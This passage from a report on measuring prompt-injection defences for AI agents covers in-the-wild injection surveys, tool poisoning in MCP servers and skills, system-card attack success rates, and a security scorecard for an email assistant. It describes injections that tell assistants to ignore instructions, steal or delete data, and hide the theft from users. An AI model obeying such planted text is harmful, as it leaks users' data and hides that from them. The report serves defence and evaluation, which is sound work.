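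The live bounty did not test a complete Claude product. Anthropic removed its probes and other product defences, while competitors' models ran in their normal public set-up, including any safeguards. Anthropic reasonably regards its result as a lower bound on how well its deployed systems would resist attack. However, a product with wider permissions than those in the 11 scenarios could suffer greater harm.

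Outside testing can continue after launch. The UK AI Security Institute continually tests OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent, independently of any release. Similar ongoing tests for prompt injection would suit products whose models and tools change every few weeks.

### Attacks in the wild

In April 2026, Google published the broadest public search for real injections. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages, for well-known phrases such as commands to ignore instructions. They used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, then checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote injections.

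Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading, which wastes their time and computing power. A few attempts aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

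These findings support the view that few attackers were using advanced injections on the open web at the time. But a search for familiar phrases mostly finds crude attacks. It would have missed the restructuring email from the first section, which contains no command to ignore anything. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, so it provides very little evidence about what reaches an email assistant.

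Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a report by one such company, Forcepoint, published in the same week as Google's. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from another, Palo Alto Networks, also reports injections on live web pages.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), also published by a vendor, covers AI's role in attacks over twelve months. According to ChannelLife, the report found that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold. Attacks may not have risen fivefold, because detections also increase when the vendor gains customers or improves its detector. Check Point Research also rates 5.91% of AI prompts from business services firms as high-risk, but that figure reflects the risk of staff exposing sensitive data, not how often outsiders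 attack.

Ox Security, which sells software-security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these were packages from the npm and PyPI registries, MCP servers and agent skills. Prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, appeared in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious. Because these percentages cover only flagged items, they don't show how common such attacks are among all MCP servers and skills.

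Snyk, also a vendor, gives a figure with a clearer denominator. Its automated scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public collection, found critical security problems in 534. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious cases, or 1.9% of the total. Neither survey shows how many people installed these components or what they lost.

### Why few incidents prove little

The number of incidents a company knows about is roughly

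$$K = A \times a \times d,$$

where $A$ is the number of attacks that arrive, $a$ is the share that succeed and $d$ is the share of successes that somebody detects. Three companies could each report one incident a year for very different reasons.

| Explanation | Attacks | Succeed | Detected | Known incidents | Actual hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 50 | 4% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Weak detection | 5,000 | 4% | 0.5% | 1 | 200 |
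| Good defence | 5,000 | 0.04% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Weak detection is a serious possibility because a user usually sees only the assistant's final reply, and an injection can tell the assistant not to mention the theft. The company with few attacks is safe for now but would suffer if attackers began targeting it. To tell these cases apart, a company needs two figures from outside its incident list. It can estimate $d$ by running drills, and it can find a minimum for $A$ by searching stored messages for hostile instructions, including those the assistant ignored. Low incident counts indicate good defence only if attacks are arriving and the company would notice the successful ones.

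### What developers publish

Most customers cannot run these tests on the provider's side, so they depend on what the provider discloses. VentureBeat compared the system cards of three developers in March 2026 and of four in June. The last column updates the comparison.

| Developer | Published by June 2026 | Published since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success rates for four kinds of use, with and without safeguards, and a live bounty | The same kinds of result for newer models |
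| OpenAI | Benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and one score for known attacks through connectors for GPT-5.5 | Rates for GPT-Red's direct and indirect attacks, and Gray Swan results for up to 15 attempts |
| Google | Claims of greater resistance for Gemini 3, without success rates | A rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, in Anthropic's card |
| Meta | AgentDojo results for its guardrails, which cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% | A rate for Muse Spark, in Anthropic's card |

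OpenAI has changed the most. TechRepublic reported in August that the company added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card after publishing it. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated log of corrections. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

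Results from different cards are hard to compare. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security, put Sol at 20.0% on this benchmark. OpenAI's 27.0% comes from a larger set of 1,810 attacks, some of them from a later competition. Gray Swan also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Astra's 8.5% therefore should not be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

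OpenAI has dropped its test of known attacks through connectors because recent models score almost perfectly on it. The test is now less useful for comparing strong models, but it can still show whether old failures have returned. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on it and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic is also replacing an older Gray Swan benchmark as its main comparison, though it still included the old results in the Sonnet 5 card. Developers should keep running retired tests and report any drop in scores.

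Builders also need to check which configuration a figure describes. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's low attack success rates for browser use with safeguards apply to Anthropic's own products. A company that builds its email assistant on the API gets the model without those safeguards.

These cards contain test results but very little about operation. Anthropic has published how often users approve requests and how often a classifier would refuse live queries, but customers also need the number of confirmed hijacks per million sessions, the times to detect and contain them, and the share that reached a sink. Developers have a fair reason to withhold working attacks, but totals published a few months late would give attackers little help. The commercial reason for withholding figures is probably stronger, because a developer that publishes a high figure looks worse than one that publishes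 nothing. Customers can weaken that reason by treating a missing figure as an untested risk when they choose a supplier.

### A scorecard for the email assistant

The scorecard below assumes a January launch and the 30 June expiry date from the testable objective in the previous section. The targets are illustrative. The containment target is ten minutes because the product sends held messages after ten minutes.

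| Measure | Target | Method | Retest | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential text | None in 1,500 tasks, ten attempts each | Outside attackers practise on a full copy | 30 June | That an untried attack would fail |
| Largest loss from one hijack | Ten files, none from payroll or medical folders | A script controls every tool call | 1 April | That the ten files are unimportant |
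| Hijacks stopped before a sink | 180 of 200 staged cases | The same script, with all checks on | 1 April | That attackers will choose the cases it stops |
| Time to detect and contain | Under ten minutes in 18 of 20 drills | Unannounced drills, some at night | Monthly | That staff could handle a thousand hijacks at once |
| Time to fix | Seven days, with sending disabled meanwhile | Dated records and a retest | After each incident | That variants of the attack fail |
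| False alarms | At most 30 a day | Staff classify every alarm | Monthly | That the detector catches attacks |
| Approvals | Two per user per week, with 80% of planted bad requests refused | Logs and planted requests | 1 April | That users can spot a better lie |
| Log coverage | Every sent message explained | Comparison with the mail server | Daily | That anyone reads the log |
| Recurrence | No fixed attack works, in 20 wordings each | Automatic test | Every release | Resistance to new techniques |
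| Price of first break | Over 400 expert hours | Paid attackers record their time | 30 June | That a richer attacker would give up |
| Ordinary requests completed | At least 78% of 1,500 | Sample of real requests | 30 June | That every group of users is served equally well |

The company should not average these measures into one score. A slow response to drills might be tolerable if the largest possible loss is small, but quick responses don't make up for an assistant that can open the payroll folder. If a hard limit fails, the company should take the affected function out of service the same day. A missed rate target goes to the operations director, who can accept the higher risk in writing or narrow the assistant's permissions.

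Nobody knows yet whether such a scorecard predicts losses. Insurers or a regulator could find out by collecting scorecards from a few hundred operators and comparing them with incidents over the next two years. If operators that contained attacks quickly lost less than others with similar attack success rates, builders would have good reason to move money from model testing to drills. If the largest permitted loss were the only row that predicted losses, measuring most of the others would not be worth the expense.

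### Changes that void earlier results

A result describes one configuration, and the assistant will not keep the same one for long.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version or reasoning setting | Leaks, recurrence, price of first break, completed requests, approvals | Hard limits that the script tested |
| Tool added or altered | Leaks, largest loss, staged hijacks, log coverage | Measures for functions the tool cannot affect |
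| Wider permissions | Largest loss, hard limits, leaks, price of first break | False alarms, if incoming messages are the same |
| System prompt, detector or approval rule | Leaks, staged hijacks, false alarms, approvals, completed requests | Hard limits in separate code |

A new model can also change which safeguards are worth having. OpenAI tested its agents in simulated workplaces where unclear instructions made mistakes likely, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The tests concerned mistakes more than attacks, but they show that approval requests that justify the interruptions with one model may add little with the next. Probes need to be retrained as well as retested after a change of model, because their weights fit the old model's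 internal states.

Changing the safeguards can matter even when the model stays the same. In May, 0.5% of browser attack attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. The Sonnet 5 card lists a rate of 0.08% for the same model with updated safeguards, which is one successful attempt instead of about six.

Wider permissions can do the most damage without changing the attack success rate. If the company lets the assistant open the finance folder, the model is no easier to deceive, but the same successful email now exposes the company's accounts.

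Some changes happen without the company's knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers in Ox's survey ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, so a customer can neither inspect the running code nor prevent an update. A daily comparison of tool descriptions would reveal a new description, but it would miss new code if the description stayed the same. For tools that can access mail or files, the company can host its own copy and pin the version. It can also pin the model version if the provider offers fixed versions, and run a small set of known attacks every day to catch unannounced changes.

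Results also go out of date when the product stays the same, because attackers learn. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem one can solve and then move on from. Each row of the scorecard therefore needs a retest date or an event that triggers a retest. Once the date passes or the event occurs, the company should treat the measure as unknown.
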